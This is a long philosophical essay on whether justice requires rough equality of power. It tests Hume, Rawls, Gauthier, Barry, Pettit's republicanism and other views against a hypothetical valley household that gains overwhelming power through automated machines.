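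Rawls would give the same basic rights to someone who can do terrible harm and someone who can do only a little, however much their power to threaten differs. But if approximate equality decided who has claims, a third person who can do no harm might have no rights at all, even though she is only slightly weaker than the second. If a theory refuses to reward people for being dangerous, it should not exclude her because she is harmless.

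Rawls called first principles unconditional but limited them to the circumstances of justice in the same sentence: "Being unconditional, they always hold (under the circumstances of justice)". Elsewhere he described the conceptions of justice he was comparing as holding whatever the circumstances or state of society. He may have meant only that the principles suit human life in general. He called his theory one of "human justice" and placed God and the angels outside it because they are free of human limitations. But a person who owns powerful machines still has a body, limited knowledge and a tendency to favour himself, so this exclusion would not obviously apply to him.

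### The natural duty of justice

Rawls distinguished two ways institutions can bind a person. Obligations arise from voluntary acts, such as taking office or accepting the benefits of a fair scheme. Natural duties apply to people whatever they have agreed to or accepted, so someone who never promised to be kind still has a duty not to be cruel. Other natural duties include helping those in need and supporting just institutions. Natural duties hold between all people "as equal moral persons".

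The natural duty of justice would bind a group with superior AI even if the group took nothing from the society around it. This duty requires people to comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help establish new ones when the burden is not too great, which great power would usually make easier. The group might argue that it has no continuing obligation to a society from which it no longer takes anything. It may still have obligations from the past, though, if it built its machines with the help of fair institutions whose benefits it accepted. Rawls thought that privileged people usually acquire more obligations of this kind than others do.

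Rawls thought that the chief value of the natural duty to help others is the trust people have in one another when they know that others would help, and that it matters little if a particular person never needs help. He accepted that people's own possible need for help is an argument for the duty, but not the main one. A sceptic might still suspect that natural duties are bargains, and that the holder of superior AI has no reason to accept this one because he will never need help. But the parties would choose the duty without knowing who will need help, so someone who later finds that he needs none cannot withdraw for that reason.

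### Moral personality as the basis of equality

In section 77, Rawls asked which features of human beings entitle them to equal justice. He answered that moral personality does, regardless of strength or usefulness to others. Moral personality consists of the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, expressed in a plan of life, and the capacity for a sense of justice, a desire to apply and act on principles of justice.

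Rawls compared having the capacity for a sense of justice to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Likewise, people differ in how well they reason about justice, but everyone above a low minimum has the same basic rights. The capacity need not be developed yet, so infants qualify too. Rawls set aside the case of people who permanently lack it and said that his principles do not cover animals.

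This answer conflicts with Hume's in the case of his powerless creatures, who are rational and feel resentment. If they can also understand and act on principles of justice, they meet every requirement in section 77, and Rawls would have to grant them equal rights. He did keep an element of reciprocity, writing that "Those who can give justice are owed justice". But people give justice by respecting others' claims, which they can do without being able to hurt or enrich anybody.

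Rawls admitted that he had not strictly proved this account of equality, and called it the natural completion of his theory. But he argued for it and for the natural duties at much greater length than for rough equality of power, which he took from earlier writers in a few lines. So where the condition about power conflicts with them, it seems reasonable to give it up, or to treat it as a description of ordinary human societies. This is an interpretation, and a reader who thinks all justice depends on mutual benefit could instead treat section 22 as the more basic part of the theory.

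### The later books

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls adapted his theory to the lasting disagreement between reasonable religious and philosophical views, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. His summaries of the circumstances of justice there and in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) mention moderate scarcity and this disagreement, but not rough equality of power. The omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because his short summaries in *A Theory of Justice* also omit equality.

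Rawls's writing on membership is better evidence. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain, he later held that the two moral capacities are both necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. In *A Theory of Justice* he had called them sufficient and left open whether they were necessary. If they are sufficient, a person who has them doesn't lose equal standing within a society by becoming too weak to resist.

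People could still dispute who belongs to the society. In a preface written in 1990, Rawls described citizens as "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Neighbours whose labour nobody wants may be able to cooperate but have no one to cooperate with. The owners of the machines could then claim that they and their neighbours no longer form one society, and so do not have to share the machines' output. The owners would still have natural duties to their neighbours, because these duties hold between people whatever institutions they share. On Rawls's view, the neighbours' claim not to be harmed is therefore more secure than their claim to a share.

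The same preface gives a reason to reject the owners' argument. Rawls favoured spreading the ownership of productive assets widely, to keep a small part of society from controlling the economy and, indirectly, political life. He wanted citizens to be in a position to cooperate "on a footing of mutual respect". On this view, just institutions should create and maintain a degree of equality in power. If a few members of a society came to own all of its powerful AI, its institutions would have failed to do this, and the owners could hardly use that failure to show that they owed the others nothing.

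### What fails when equality fails

Hume, Hart and Rawls would describe the loss of equality differently. Suppose again that a group with superior AI wants the river valley it once promised to leave to its neighbours. For Hume, if the neighbours cannot resist, their right to the valley no longer binds the group, which owes them only gentle usage.

On Hart's account, the group has lost a prudential reason not to seize the valley, and the neighbours have lost the power to punish the group if it does. Law may continue among the group's members, who could even pass a statute authorising the seizure. Hart would call the statute law if it met the system's tests of validity, but would add that it might be too wicked to obey.

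Rawls's position is less clear. If we apply section 22 strictly, there may be no occasion for justice between the group and its neighbours. But if we follow what he wrote about natural duties and moral personality, the neighbours keep their claim to the valley and lose only the assurance that anyone will respect it. They might even sign the valley away in return for protection, as Hart expected the weak to do. Rawls held that extorted promises are void and that consent to clearly unjust arrangements does not bind, so on his view signing would not give the group a right to the valley.

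## Whether justice loses its use or its binding force when power is unequal

Imagine 101 households in a valley. They help one another at harvest, take turns watching for thieves at night, and leave one another's fields alone. Then one household buys machines that plant, harvest, guard its land and repair themselves. It no longer needs help with the harvest or the watch, and the other hundred could not get past its defences even if they all attacked together. It now wants a meadow that belongs to one of them. Would taking the meadow be unjust?

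People who list approximate equality of power among the circumstances of justice might mean that rules of justice would do no good without it, which makes it a usefulness condition. Or they might mean that without it a particular agent would have no obligation to follow the rules, even if the rules would do others much good, which makes it a binding condition.

Property rules are plainly still useful in the valley, even with the machines. The hundred still farm and need to know whose field is whose, and they would gain even more from a rule that stopped the automated household from taking whatever it likes. So justice can be useful without equality of power. Anyone who thinks the household can take the meadow without injustice has to argue instead that justice binds only when power is roughly equal, and explain why strength would cancel the household's duty.

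### Hume's cases under the two readings

Hume treated all his cases as showing that justice lapses when it is useless, but they differ in who would gain from the rules.

| Hume's case | Who would gain from rules of property | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Nobody, since everyone has plenty | A usefulness condition |
| Perfect generosity | Nobody, since everyone shares already | A usefulness condition |
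| Self-sufficient beings who have no dealings with each other | Nobody | A usefulness condition |
| Shipwreck or famine | The owners of what is left, at the cost of other people's lives | A usefulness condition, if we weigh gains against losses |
| A virtuous man among ruffians | Everyone, if all kept the rules; only the ruffians, if he alone did | A binding condition about how others behave |
| Creatures too weak to resist | The creatures, greatly | A binding condition about how strong others are |

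In discussing Hume's shipwreck example, Cruise imagines a captain who has told everyone aboard that only he may touch his prized lifejacket. When the ship goes down, a passenger is permitted to grab it anyway. A strict rule of property would still do the captain some good, so Hume cannot have meant that rules lapse only when nobody would gain from them. He presumably meant that they lapse when they do more harm than good. But by that standard, the rules should cover the creatures, because protecting their possessions would do them enormous good and relatively little harm to their masters.

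The example of the ruffians seems to support Hume better, because the rules would do good there if everyone kept them, yet the virtuous man is still free to ignore them. In *Justice and Reciprocity*, Lister (2010) distinguishes two explanations for this freedom. One is that keeping the rules when no one else does might ruin him, which is too much to ask. The other is that it would be futile, because rules of property exist to make everyone better off through stable, peaceful dealings, and one man's restraint among thieves does nothing to bring that about.

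Neither explanation excuses the automated household. If it restrained itself, it would lose a meadow but still survive. Its restraint would not be futile, because it would be enough by itself to make a hundred families secure. Unlike the ruffians, who refuse to keep the rules, the families keep them and would go on doing so. The creatures are therefore the only case on Hume's list in which anyone loses the protection of justice merely for being weak, and none of the other cases supports treating the creatures that way.

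### Conditions for rules to arise

Equality could also matter in a third way, by helping to explain where rules come from. In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, Estlund (2016) distinguishes the conditions in which people need rules for settling conflicts from those in which such rules will emerge and those in which the standard of justice applies. He also asks which people need justice when a society is said to need it. The powerful may do better without rules, even if constant conflict does them some harm.

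If rules emerge only when everyone gains from them, the automated household and the hundred would never have developed rules between them had the household always been so strong. But a rule benefiting only the hundred might still be just if it did emerge. Hume's account of convention is quite convincing as a theory of how neighbours of similar strength come to respect one another's fields, but Estlund thinks it is a mistake to use a theory about which rules will arise as a test of which rules are just.

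Estlund thinks that justice applies wherever people's aims or beliefs put them at odds. He imagines several people who each have a parent dying of the same disease, with only one dose of the cure between them. A question of justice arises even if none of them is wicked or unusually selfish. On his view, one would also arise between the automated household and its neighbour, because they want the same meadow.

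He does give conventions a role in settling details. Many different systems of property could be just, and the valley has to adopt one before anybody can say exactly where the meadow ends. But details can stay settled after the practice that settled them has lapsed, as people might go on driving on the left after the law requiring it expired. The boundaries the households drew when they were equals would therefore still determine whose meadow it is. If everyone ignored the old rules for long enough, the details might lapse too, leaving only what every acceptable system would require. This implies that a household that had always been overwhelmingly strong and had never shared boundaries with anyone would have less definite duties about land than one that became strong last year.

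Estlund also holds that whether an arrangement is in everyone's interest has no bearing on whether justice requires it. He acknowledges that he does not argue for this claim, which is the one defenders of mutual advantage deny.

### Gauthier's morality of bargains

David Gauthier defended mutual advantage most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His aim, as Margaret Moore explains, was to derive morality from the choices of rational agents who care only about their own interests, so that nobody could ask why he should be moral. The argument runs roughly like this:

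1. It is rational for each person to pursue his own aims, whatever they are.
2. People do far better by cooperating, but they will cooperate only with someone they expect to keep his side of a bargain.
3. People can often tell who is trustworthy, so it pays to be trustworthy, even though this sometimes means passing up a chance to cheat.
4. Morality consists of the constraints that such people would accept in a fair bargain.
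5. If someone has nothing to gain from cooperating with another person, this argument gives him no constraints toward that person.

Suppose that before the machines came, the household in the valley could harvest 60 sacks of grain alone or 100 with its neighbours' help. It gave up 10 sacks by not stealing from their fields, so cooperating still left it 30 sacks better off. With the machines, it harvests 1,000 sacks whether or not anyone helps, so it gives up 10 sacks by not stealing and gets nothing in return.

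Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that when people are unequal, one may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory the stronger party would have no reason to refrain. He conceded, in a passage quoted in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden 2019), that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". His theory would also exclude the hundred households, although they are healthy adults who worked for their living until the machines arrived.

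Gauthier's trustworthy people keep their bargains even after these stop benefiting them, so perhaps the household would still have to return seed it had borrowed. But a reputation for trustworthiness benefits only someone who will want partners again, and this household may never want any.

### The masters who free their slaves

Gauthier thought there were limits to what the strong could demand from the people they bargain with. He argued this with a story in which masters force slaves to work, which uses up the masters' resources and hurts the slaves. Both would be better off if the masters stopped using force and the slaves went on serving them willingly, so the two sides agree to this. But once the slaves are freed, they have no reason to go on serving, since they accepted the terms only because of the force, which has now ended.

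Gauthier concluded that people will not willingly keep a bargain whose terms reflect earlier coercion. A stable bargain has to start from a position that nobody has improved by making others worse off. He called this requirement the Lockean proviso, after Locke's condition that a person who takes land should leave enough, and as good, for others. (A person may still make others worse off if that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off himself.)

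Suppose the automated household dams the stream and then offers to let the water through in return for the meadow. The neighbours agree, because losing a meadow is better than losing their crops. On Gauthier's account, this bargain is bad for the same reason as the masters' bargain. The household improved its position by making the neighbours worse off, and they will take the meadow back as soon as they can.

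However, the story works because the masters still need the slaves' labour, and willing labour is cheaper than forced labour. The automated household needs no one's labour. It only needs the neighbours to stay off the meadow, and as long as its machines run, they can keep the neighbours away at almost no cost. The household therefore does not face the instability that gave the masters a reason to bargain fairly. Gauthier thought that cooperation without the proviso tends to depend on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology, and the household has superior technology. The proviso also constrains only people who expect to cooperate, so it does not stop a household that wants no bargain from taking the meadow.

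Gauthier's theory therefore gives people the least protection when they need it most. Whether this is an objection to the theory depends on its aim. If Gauthier wanted to find constraints that even a purely selfish person has reason to accept, he may have found roughly the right ones, though unfortunately they don't cover everybody. If he wanted to say what people owe one another, the case of the hundred households looks like a counterexample.

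### Barry's two kinds of justice

Brian Barry took it as a counterexample. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he contrasted justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. On both views, principles of justice are terms on which people could agree. Justice as mutual advantage lets someone who would do well without an agreement hold out for more, while justice as impartiality rules this out by requiring terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

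Barry argued that rough equality belongs only to the first. If justice is a bargain among selfish people, then they must be about equally strong, since otherwise some of them would do better by refusing to bargain. Barry's main reason for rejecting this view, as Lister summarises it, was that great inequality makes domination a feasible alternative to cooperation, so the requirement of mutual benefit permits deeply unjust rules. If justice is what people can justify to one another, the condition has no work to do. The automated household would have to give its neighbour a reason for taking the meadow that she could accept, and "you can't stop us" is not such a reason. Barry found both kinds of justice mixed together in Rawls, which would explain why the equality condition sits so awkwardly in Rawls's theory. (He had already attacked the condition in a 1978 paper about future generations.)

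A follower of Gauthier will ask why the household should care about justifying itself. Barry's answer was that people commonly want to be able to defend their conduct on grounds other than their own advantage. Many do, but some don't, and Barry's theory offers less to persuade them than Gauthier's would, though it still implies that they act unjustly. The theory is more vulnerable on the question of who must receive a justification. If the household denies that the hundred have any standing to demand one, Barry can reply that they are people with lives of their own to lead, but his argument then depends mostly on that claim about equal standing.

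### Buchanan on who counts as a contributor

In "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), Allen Buchanan criticised the view that only people who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice. His alternative, subject-centred justice, bases a person's rights on facts about her, such as her needs or her capacity to direct her own life, regardless of how useful or dangerous she is to others.

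He also challenged the view that people who cannot contribute have no rights by asking whether others could then use them for experiments on pain or cast them in bronze to make lifelike statues. Cruise replies on Hume's behalf that duties of humanity would still forbid this. That answers his examples, but it doesn't give the hundred households a claim to their land.

Buchanan's other argument is harder for a defender of reciprocity to answer. Whether a person can contribute depends partly on the scheme of cooperation other people have set up. A strong labourer who cannot read contributes a great deal on a farm and very little in an office. The hundred households contributed to the valley's harvests until one household automated its farming, though they have lost none of their strength or skill since. If rights depend on contribution, the automated household cancelled its neighbours' rights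 by buying equipment. A theory of reciprocity also cannot settle whether it was fair to reorganise the valley's farming in that way, because under such a theory, who has claims depends on which scheme is already in place.

The subject-centred view clearly implies that the household must leave the meadow alone, but it is much less definite about everything else. A person's needs may give her a claim to food, but whether she has a claim to a share of a thousand sacks she did not help to grow requires further argument. Applying the view also requires specifying which facts about a person matter and how much, and philosophers who accept it disagree about this.

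### Reciprocity from people who are willing but unable

Allan Gibbard attributed to Rawls a position between Gauthier's and Barry's. On this view, people can be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well, which is neither selfish bargaining nor strict impartiality. Barry answered that this still means returning like for like, so it can exclude anyone who has no benefits to give.

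Lister tries to rescue reciprocity from that answer by distinguishing people who are unwilling to reciprocate from people who are unable to. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. That relationship has to be mutual, so I have no duty to share with someone who would refuse to share with me if our positions were reversed. But a severely disabled person who produces nothing shows no disrespect to anybody. On his view, our duties depend on a reasonable assurance that others will do their part if they can, not on whether they produce more than they consume.

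Lister holds that some duties are unconditional. We must not murder or torture even people who would do it to us, and we must rescue a drowning person if it takes little sacrifice, even if he would have let us drown. These duties protect something that matters apart from the relationship, such as a life. Duties to share fairly are different because they concern how much people have relative to each other, and he thinks inequality matters mainly for what it expresses about how people regard each other. Lister develops the same idea in his book *Justice and Reciprocity* (2024), where he treats reciprocity as a condition that limits other duties but also has limits itself.

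On this view, the hundred households keep their standing because they would gladly help with the harvest if asked. The automated household cannot treat their lack of usefulness as a refusal to cooperate. This seems to me the most natural way to preserve the appeal of reciprocity without making rights depend on strength.

Lister's argument helps them less with the thousand sacks of grain, because it concerns how people share what they produce by cooperating, and the household can say that its machines work without anyone else's cooperation. He also holds that Rawls's natural duty of justice includes no duty to share wealth fairly outside shared institutions. Whether the household owes a share therefore depends largely on whether it may leave the valley's institutions once it stops needing them, and Lister's distinction between the unwilling and the unable does not settle that. One could argue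 that a household that leaves to avoid sharing has become the unwilling party.

### Interdependence instead of equal power

Other writers think that Hume's critics have attacked the wrong condition. Hope (2010) argues, against Barry and Martha Nussbaum, that Hume did not build mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice. Cruise argues that the condition Hume needed was interdependence rather than equal strength. Many animals are at least as strong as human beings, yet Hume left them out of justice. Hume argued for his other conditions by describing two extremes, such as abundance and famine. For interdependence, the extremes are creatures who depend on us completely and solitary beings who depend on nobody. Justice applies between these extremes, where people need one another and can work together on shared problems.

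This condition is more attractive than equal strength, because a weak person whom others need would satisfy it. But the automated household fails it too. It doesn't need the hundred, and they may no longer need it. Cruise's reading puts them in the position of the solitary beings. The large difference is that these households share a stream and a boundary, while solitary beings never meet. The households have no common project, but they do have a conflict over a meadow that a rule could settle.

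Duties of humanity would still apply to the household, and Sugden thinks they could be demanding. He reads Hume as explaining why people feel bound by certain rules, rather than investigating what justice really is. For Hume, a father's duty to care for his children is as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and the two differ only in what causes the feelings behind them. Humanity can also be compulsory rather than voluntary charity. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to relieve its destitute inhabitants, using local property taxes.

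If duties of humanity can be strict and courts can enforce them, Hume's conclusion is milder than his critics suppose. The neighbour could lose her property right in the meadow and still have the law's protection against destitution, but that protection, such as parish relief, would not restore the meadow to her.

In *The circumstances of justice*, Vanderschraaf (2006) argues that the conditions on the standard list are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. One of his cases is Hobbes's state of nature, where people are roughly equal, selfish and short of goods but still have no justice. He replaces the list with two more general conditions for people to *follow* norms of justice, which he defines as mutually beneficial practices that call for some sacrifice. The two conditions are based on the idea that justice requires every party to make some sacrifice so that others can have more.

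Dropping rough equality from the list does not bring the automated household back within the scope of justice, however. A practice of leaving the meadow alone would require a sacrifice from the household and bring it no benefit, so it would not be a norm of this kind. According to Sugden, Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice* (2018) holds that a theory that denies vulnerable people every advantage of justice is not a proper account of justice. Vanderschraaf's own theory permits rules that protect them but doesn't require such rules, so under it the valley might protect the hundred but would not have to.

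### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen's article "Facts and Principles" (2003) suggests a more general way to attack the equality condition. He argued that when people base their moral commitments on principles, some of those principles must hold however the world happens to be, as Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, puts it. The argument has three steps:

1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
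2. The explanation appeals to a more general principle, which does not depend on that fact.
3. Nobody can go on giving such explanations for ever, so they must end in a principle that depends on no facts.

Cohen used the example of the principle that we should keep our promises. We should keep them because people can carry out their projects only if others keep their word. That fact matters only if we should help people carry out their projects, and this second principle would hold even if promises did not help them do so. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes his conclusion from the later book version: "every fact-sensitive principle reflects a fact-insensitive principle".

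In the valley, a Humean says that the households should respect one another's fields because each can raid the others and all would lose from the raiding. That fact could matter for at least two reasons. One is that people should not lose their livelihoods. The other is that a person has to accept a restraint only if he gains from everyone's accepting it. Neither principle depends on how strong anybody is, but only the first protects the hundred from the automated household.

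Cohen's argument shows that equality of power cannot be morally basic, but a committed Humean can agree, so the argument does not refute him. He will say that his basic principle was always that *if* people can gain from mutual restraint, *then* they must practise it. The condition is false of the automated household, so the principle requires nothing of it. *How Insensitive*, a commentary on Cohen, objects that recasting a principle and its supporting fact as "if the fact holds, then the principle holds" is trivial and explains nothing. That seems right, and it creates a problem for both sides. The Humean still has to say why mutual gain should matter so much, and Cohen cannot claim to have won merely because a fact-free principle exists. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, notes that Cohen wrote little about how we could justify such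 principles.

A Humean can also reject the demand for ultimate principles as misplaced, if Sugden is right that Hume was explaining moral feelings and did not think they rested on such principles. Constructivists, who hold that principles are justified by the procedure that produces them, have a similar reply. According to *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, Cohen's thesis concerns the logical structure of principles, and he would have to take a stand on whether there are objective moral facts before he could refute people who ask how principles are justified. Hope answers Cohen differently, arguing that moral reflection has to guide action and be guided by the world, so no plausible theory can idealise the circumstances of justice away. But this argument supports rough equality as a condition of justice only while people are roughly equal in power. In the valley they no longer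 are, and a theory guided by the world would have to take account of that too.

Still, Cohen's question adds to Reid's objection that Hume left the creatures out when he counted who finds justice useful. Public usefulness sounds much more like the first answer than the second. A Humean who wants to leave the hundred unprotected has to give up public usefulness and openly adopt the second principle, as Gauthier in effect did.

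The second principle is consistent, but it makes people's claims oddly unstable. The neighbour has a right to her meadow in May, loses that right in June when the machines arrive next door, and presumably regains it if they break down in September, though nothing about her or the meadow has changed. A defender can say that a sensible household would leave the meadow alone throughout, in case its machines fail and it needs its neighbours again. That is good advice if the machines are unreliable, but it makes her security depend on how often they break down.

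## Why republicans say a kind master still wrongs those under him

Suppose the automated household never takes the meadow, likes its neighbours, and sends them grain after a bad harvest. The hundred households keep everything they own, and many live better than before. Yet they can farm, build and speak their minds only as long as the automated household allows it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party, think the neighbours already have a serious complaint.

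Republicans think that a large enough inequality of power is itself an injustice, which institutions should prevent or correct. Hume, by contrast, thought that without rough equality of power the strong owe the weak no justice.

### Domination and interference

The Romans thought a slave was unfree because he depended on his master's will, however much latitude the master gave him. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive the republican tradition, told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle.

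Pettit gives his standard definition of domination in *Republicanism* (1997), and Sparrow (2023) quotes it in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party can do as it pleases, without regard to the other's interests or opinions. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" by the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012). A power to interfere with someone is uncontrolled unless she can set the terms on which others use it.

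Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four things as interference with a choice: removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions, but lets her say what she likes, dominates her without interfering. By contrast, a drinker might give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and ask her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because he set the terms. If she made him wait just as long only because she thought it would do him good, she would dominate him.

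Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. The automated household has power over all of these choices.

### The eyeball test

Pettit proposes what he calls the eyeball test for how much protection people need from one another's power. Their protection is enough, even if incomplete, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on the reasons people have, whatever they feel, so a brave woman who stares down a tyrant still fails it because she has good reason to fear him. Rich and poor people can both pass if laws or social norms reliably stop the rich from using certain powers.

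The owner of the meadow does not pass. The household has never threatened her, but she could lose the farm if it changed its mind, so she has good reason to laugh at its jokes and not to complain about the noise of its machines. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes a similar point about slaves, who adjust their behaviour to suit a master before he does anything, so that he controls them without having to interfere.

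### Gentle usage as a kind master's treatment

The gentle usage Hume describes is exactly how a kind master treats a slave. Pettit could agree that compassion would often restrain Hume's "arbitrary lords" and still say that the main wrong would remain.

He takes an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards her and regretted his power, she would still live under it. Similarly, the household can't put things right by sending more grain, because the neighbours would still have no control over what it does to them.

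Pettit thinks people can have a complaint about domination even when nobody is to blame for it, so the kind master himself may not wrong anybody. They may have to address the complaint to a bystander that can put things right, usually the state. Torvald, for example, did not write the marriage laws that gave him power over his wife. The automated household has less of an excuse, because it bought the machines itself. If it is now stronger than any government, it is also the only party that can put things right.

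A Humean could reply that this assumes the point in dispute. Pettit describes what members of a society need to live together as equals, but Hume refused to call our dealings with the creatures society. Pettit identifies what gentle usage leaves out, but he needs a further premise about equal standing to show that the strong owe it to the weak.

### The probability of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that unused power makes anyone less free. Moen explains that on their "pure negative" view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, far stronger than everyone else, who lives in seclusion. As Simpson reports, Kramer grants that the giant dominates people but denies that he reduces their freedom.

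Their view can still explain much of what is wrong with slavery. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals already count many interferences that could happen but don't as limits on freedom, including those that would happen if a person acted in a certain way. A slave whose master would drag him back is not free to leave, even if he never tries. But as Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that on this view, whether anyone would interfere with the slave is a matter of probability. Pettit thinks this account misses the main reason the slave is unfree.

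In practice, the two views will often agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the household turns hostile or passes to a hostile heir. The chance of this happening at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so anyone who cares about probabilities should also want the neighbours to have better protection. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) considers two explanations for such agreement, that domination and the likelihood of interference might be the same thing, or that they might be distinct but usually occur together.

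The views lead to different conclusions if the household is certain never to interfere. Pettit distinguishes between someone being able to interfere with you now and the possibility that someone will one day acquire that power. That possibility should worry you only as far as it is likely. But if someone already has the power, you also have a complaint that doesn't depend on how likely they are to use it, because you are already subject to them.

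Carter and Kramer could accept this distinction and still ask why it matters to be in the power of someone who will never use it. Pettit's answer rests largely on his judgment that the kind master's slave is unfree, and Carter and Kramer do not share it. But nobody can be certain how the household's grandchildren will behave, so in real cases the three disagree mostly about remedies. Better evidence of the household's good character would reassure Carter and Kramer but would not satisfy Pettit.

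### Neighbours who could unite

Thomas Simpson argues that no one can have republican freedom. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one master is hostile, the slave clearly depends on each of the others not to join that master. Simpson thinks the slave is still at their mercy if all three are kind, because two of them could change their minds, and he would be prudent to stay on good terms with them.

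Every citizen is in a similar position, since her neighbours could unite against her. Republicans can't propose removing this power, because they rely on the people's ability to unite to keep the state in check. Without that ability, the people would no longer dominate each citizen, but the state would. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with depending on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in *Preserving republican freedom* (2018), and Pettit gives a version of that answer in his 2026 paper. He argues that the people can act together only on a few ready-made plans, such as voting a government out, and that they have no plan for persecuting a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not give them a joint power to attack cyclists. Pettit accepts that an informal group can dominate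 someone if its members know they would support one another. For example, racists in a café dominate a customer if each knows the rest would back him up in telling the customer to leave.

This reply is more convincing for settled democracies than for places where a mob can gather in minutes. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use.

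Even if everyone lives at other people's mercy, as the automated household might argue from Simpson, its neighbours are more exposed than a slave with three kind masters. If one master had a change of heart, the slave would not be in danger and the other two might even defend him, whereas a change of heart in the household would be enough to ruin its neighbours, and nobody could defend them. Simpson also says that kings, presidents and generals are unfree, because others could unite against them too. A holder of superior AI in the full sense would be an exception, and might be the only person with the freedom that republicans want for everybody.

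### Kolodny on social inferiority

Niko Kolodny also objects to the kind master, but on the different ground that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls republican worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about protection from invasion and about hierarchy. Hierarchy can exist without any power to interfere. If drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones, they interfere with nobody's choices but still put white people in a superior position. Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, and the household's power is none of these.

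As Pettit reads him, the stronger person subordinates the weaker only if he uses or welcomes his advantage, or if she submits to it. Submission includes feeling grateful that he does not use his power against her. On this account, kind treatment could make things worse. If the household enjoys being thanked for its grain, and the neighbours feel indebted for it, both help create the hierarchy.

Pettit objects that Torvald could then solve Nora's problem by disowning his power, or she could solve it by defying him, even if the law stayed the same. This objection is especially strong when one side is overwhelmingly powerful. A neighbour who defied the household might keep her self-respect, but she would be just as exposed to its power as before.

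Kolodny's view better explains why the gentle giant seems less objectionable than a generous lord. Kolodny holds that people can be superior or inferior only within genuine relationships, and the giant has none. Kolodny also holds that only individuals can be superiors. If a company owned the machines, he would say that the neighbours' complaint is against the people who run it, while Pettit would say that the company itself dominates the neighbours.

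### Power used for good ends

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) draws on both kinds of objection. Automatic authorities are automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, largely by determining what they may know and have and what options they face. Search engines and the algorithms behind welfare decisions are examples. Lazar argues that such power raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when people use it for good ends. A large benefit might outweigh these objections without answering them. To answer them, the power must be used for good ends, in the right way and by the right people. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

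During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple built a system that let phones warn people who had been near someone infected. They chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar thinks that even if the companies balanced privacy and public health correctly, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

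Gentle usage meets only the "what" standard, at best. Even if the household runs the valley's flood defences wisely, it still owes the neighbours a way to challenge its decisions and a say in who makes them. Lazar's argument is about exercised power, so it applies less clearly to a household that leaves everyone alone. The remaining objection to such a household is the republican objection to unused power.

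### What could cure domination by the overwhelmingly strong

Pettit's usual remedy is law, because laws can take away the power to dominate, whatever anyone's intentions, though someone has to enforce them. He also favours welfare for people whose skills a new technology has made worthless, partly so that others cannot exploit their need by pressing them into contracts that would leave them open to domination.

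Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI system with limited authority to govern but abilities far beyond those of any human institution. Republicans normally deal with domination by reforming institutions. Rost argues that this fails when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, because a formal right to override the stronger party is worth little if nobody can use it. The same problem arises when people command the AI.

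The household could publicly promise never to touch the meadow. This might give the owner an additional claim, but it would not end the domination, because the household would still be able to interfere. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit says that someone who believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. Pettit holds that only external checks can prevent this, unless something internal, such as a phobia, makes the person unable to interfere.

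The household could bind itself more strongly by giving something up, for example by scrapping every machine able to cross its boundary. How much this helps depends on how easily the household can reverse it. If it could replace the machines overnight, its neighbours would gain almost nothing. If replacing them would take two years, and everyone could see it happening, the neighbours would have time to organise or leave. Domination comes in degrees, so that delay would reduce it without ending it. But AI that is good at designing and building machines would tend to shorten the delay.

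Rost suggests that a powerful AI might accept limits it could overcome because human trust would help it govern. A person with such power might reason the same way, but only while he still needed people's trust. Rost also mentions Cincinnatus, the Roman dictator who resigned after sixteen days, but says the office worked partly because the community could punish a dictator who refused to leave.
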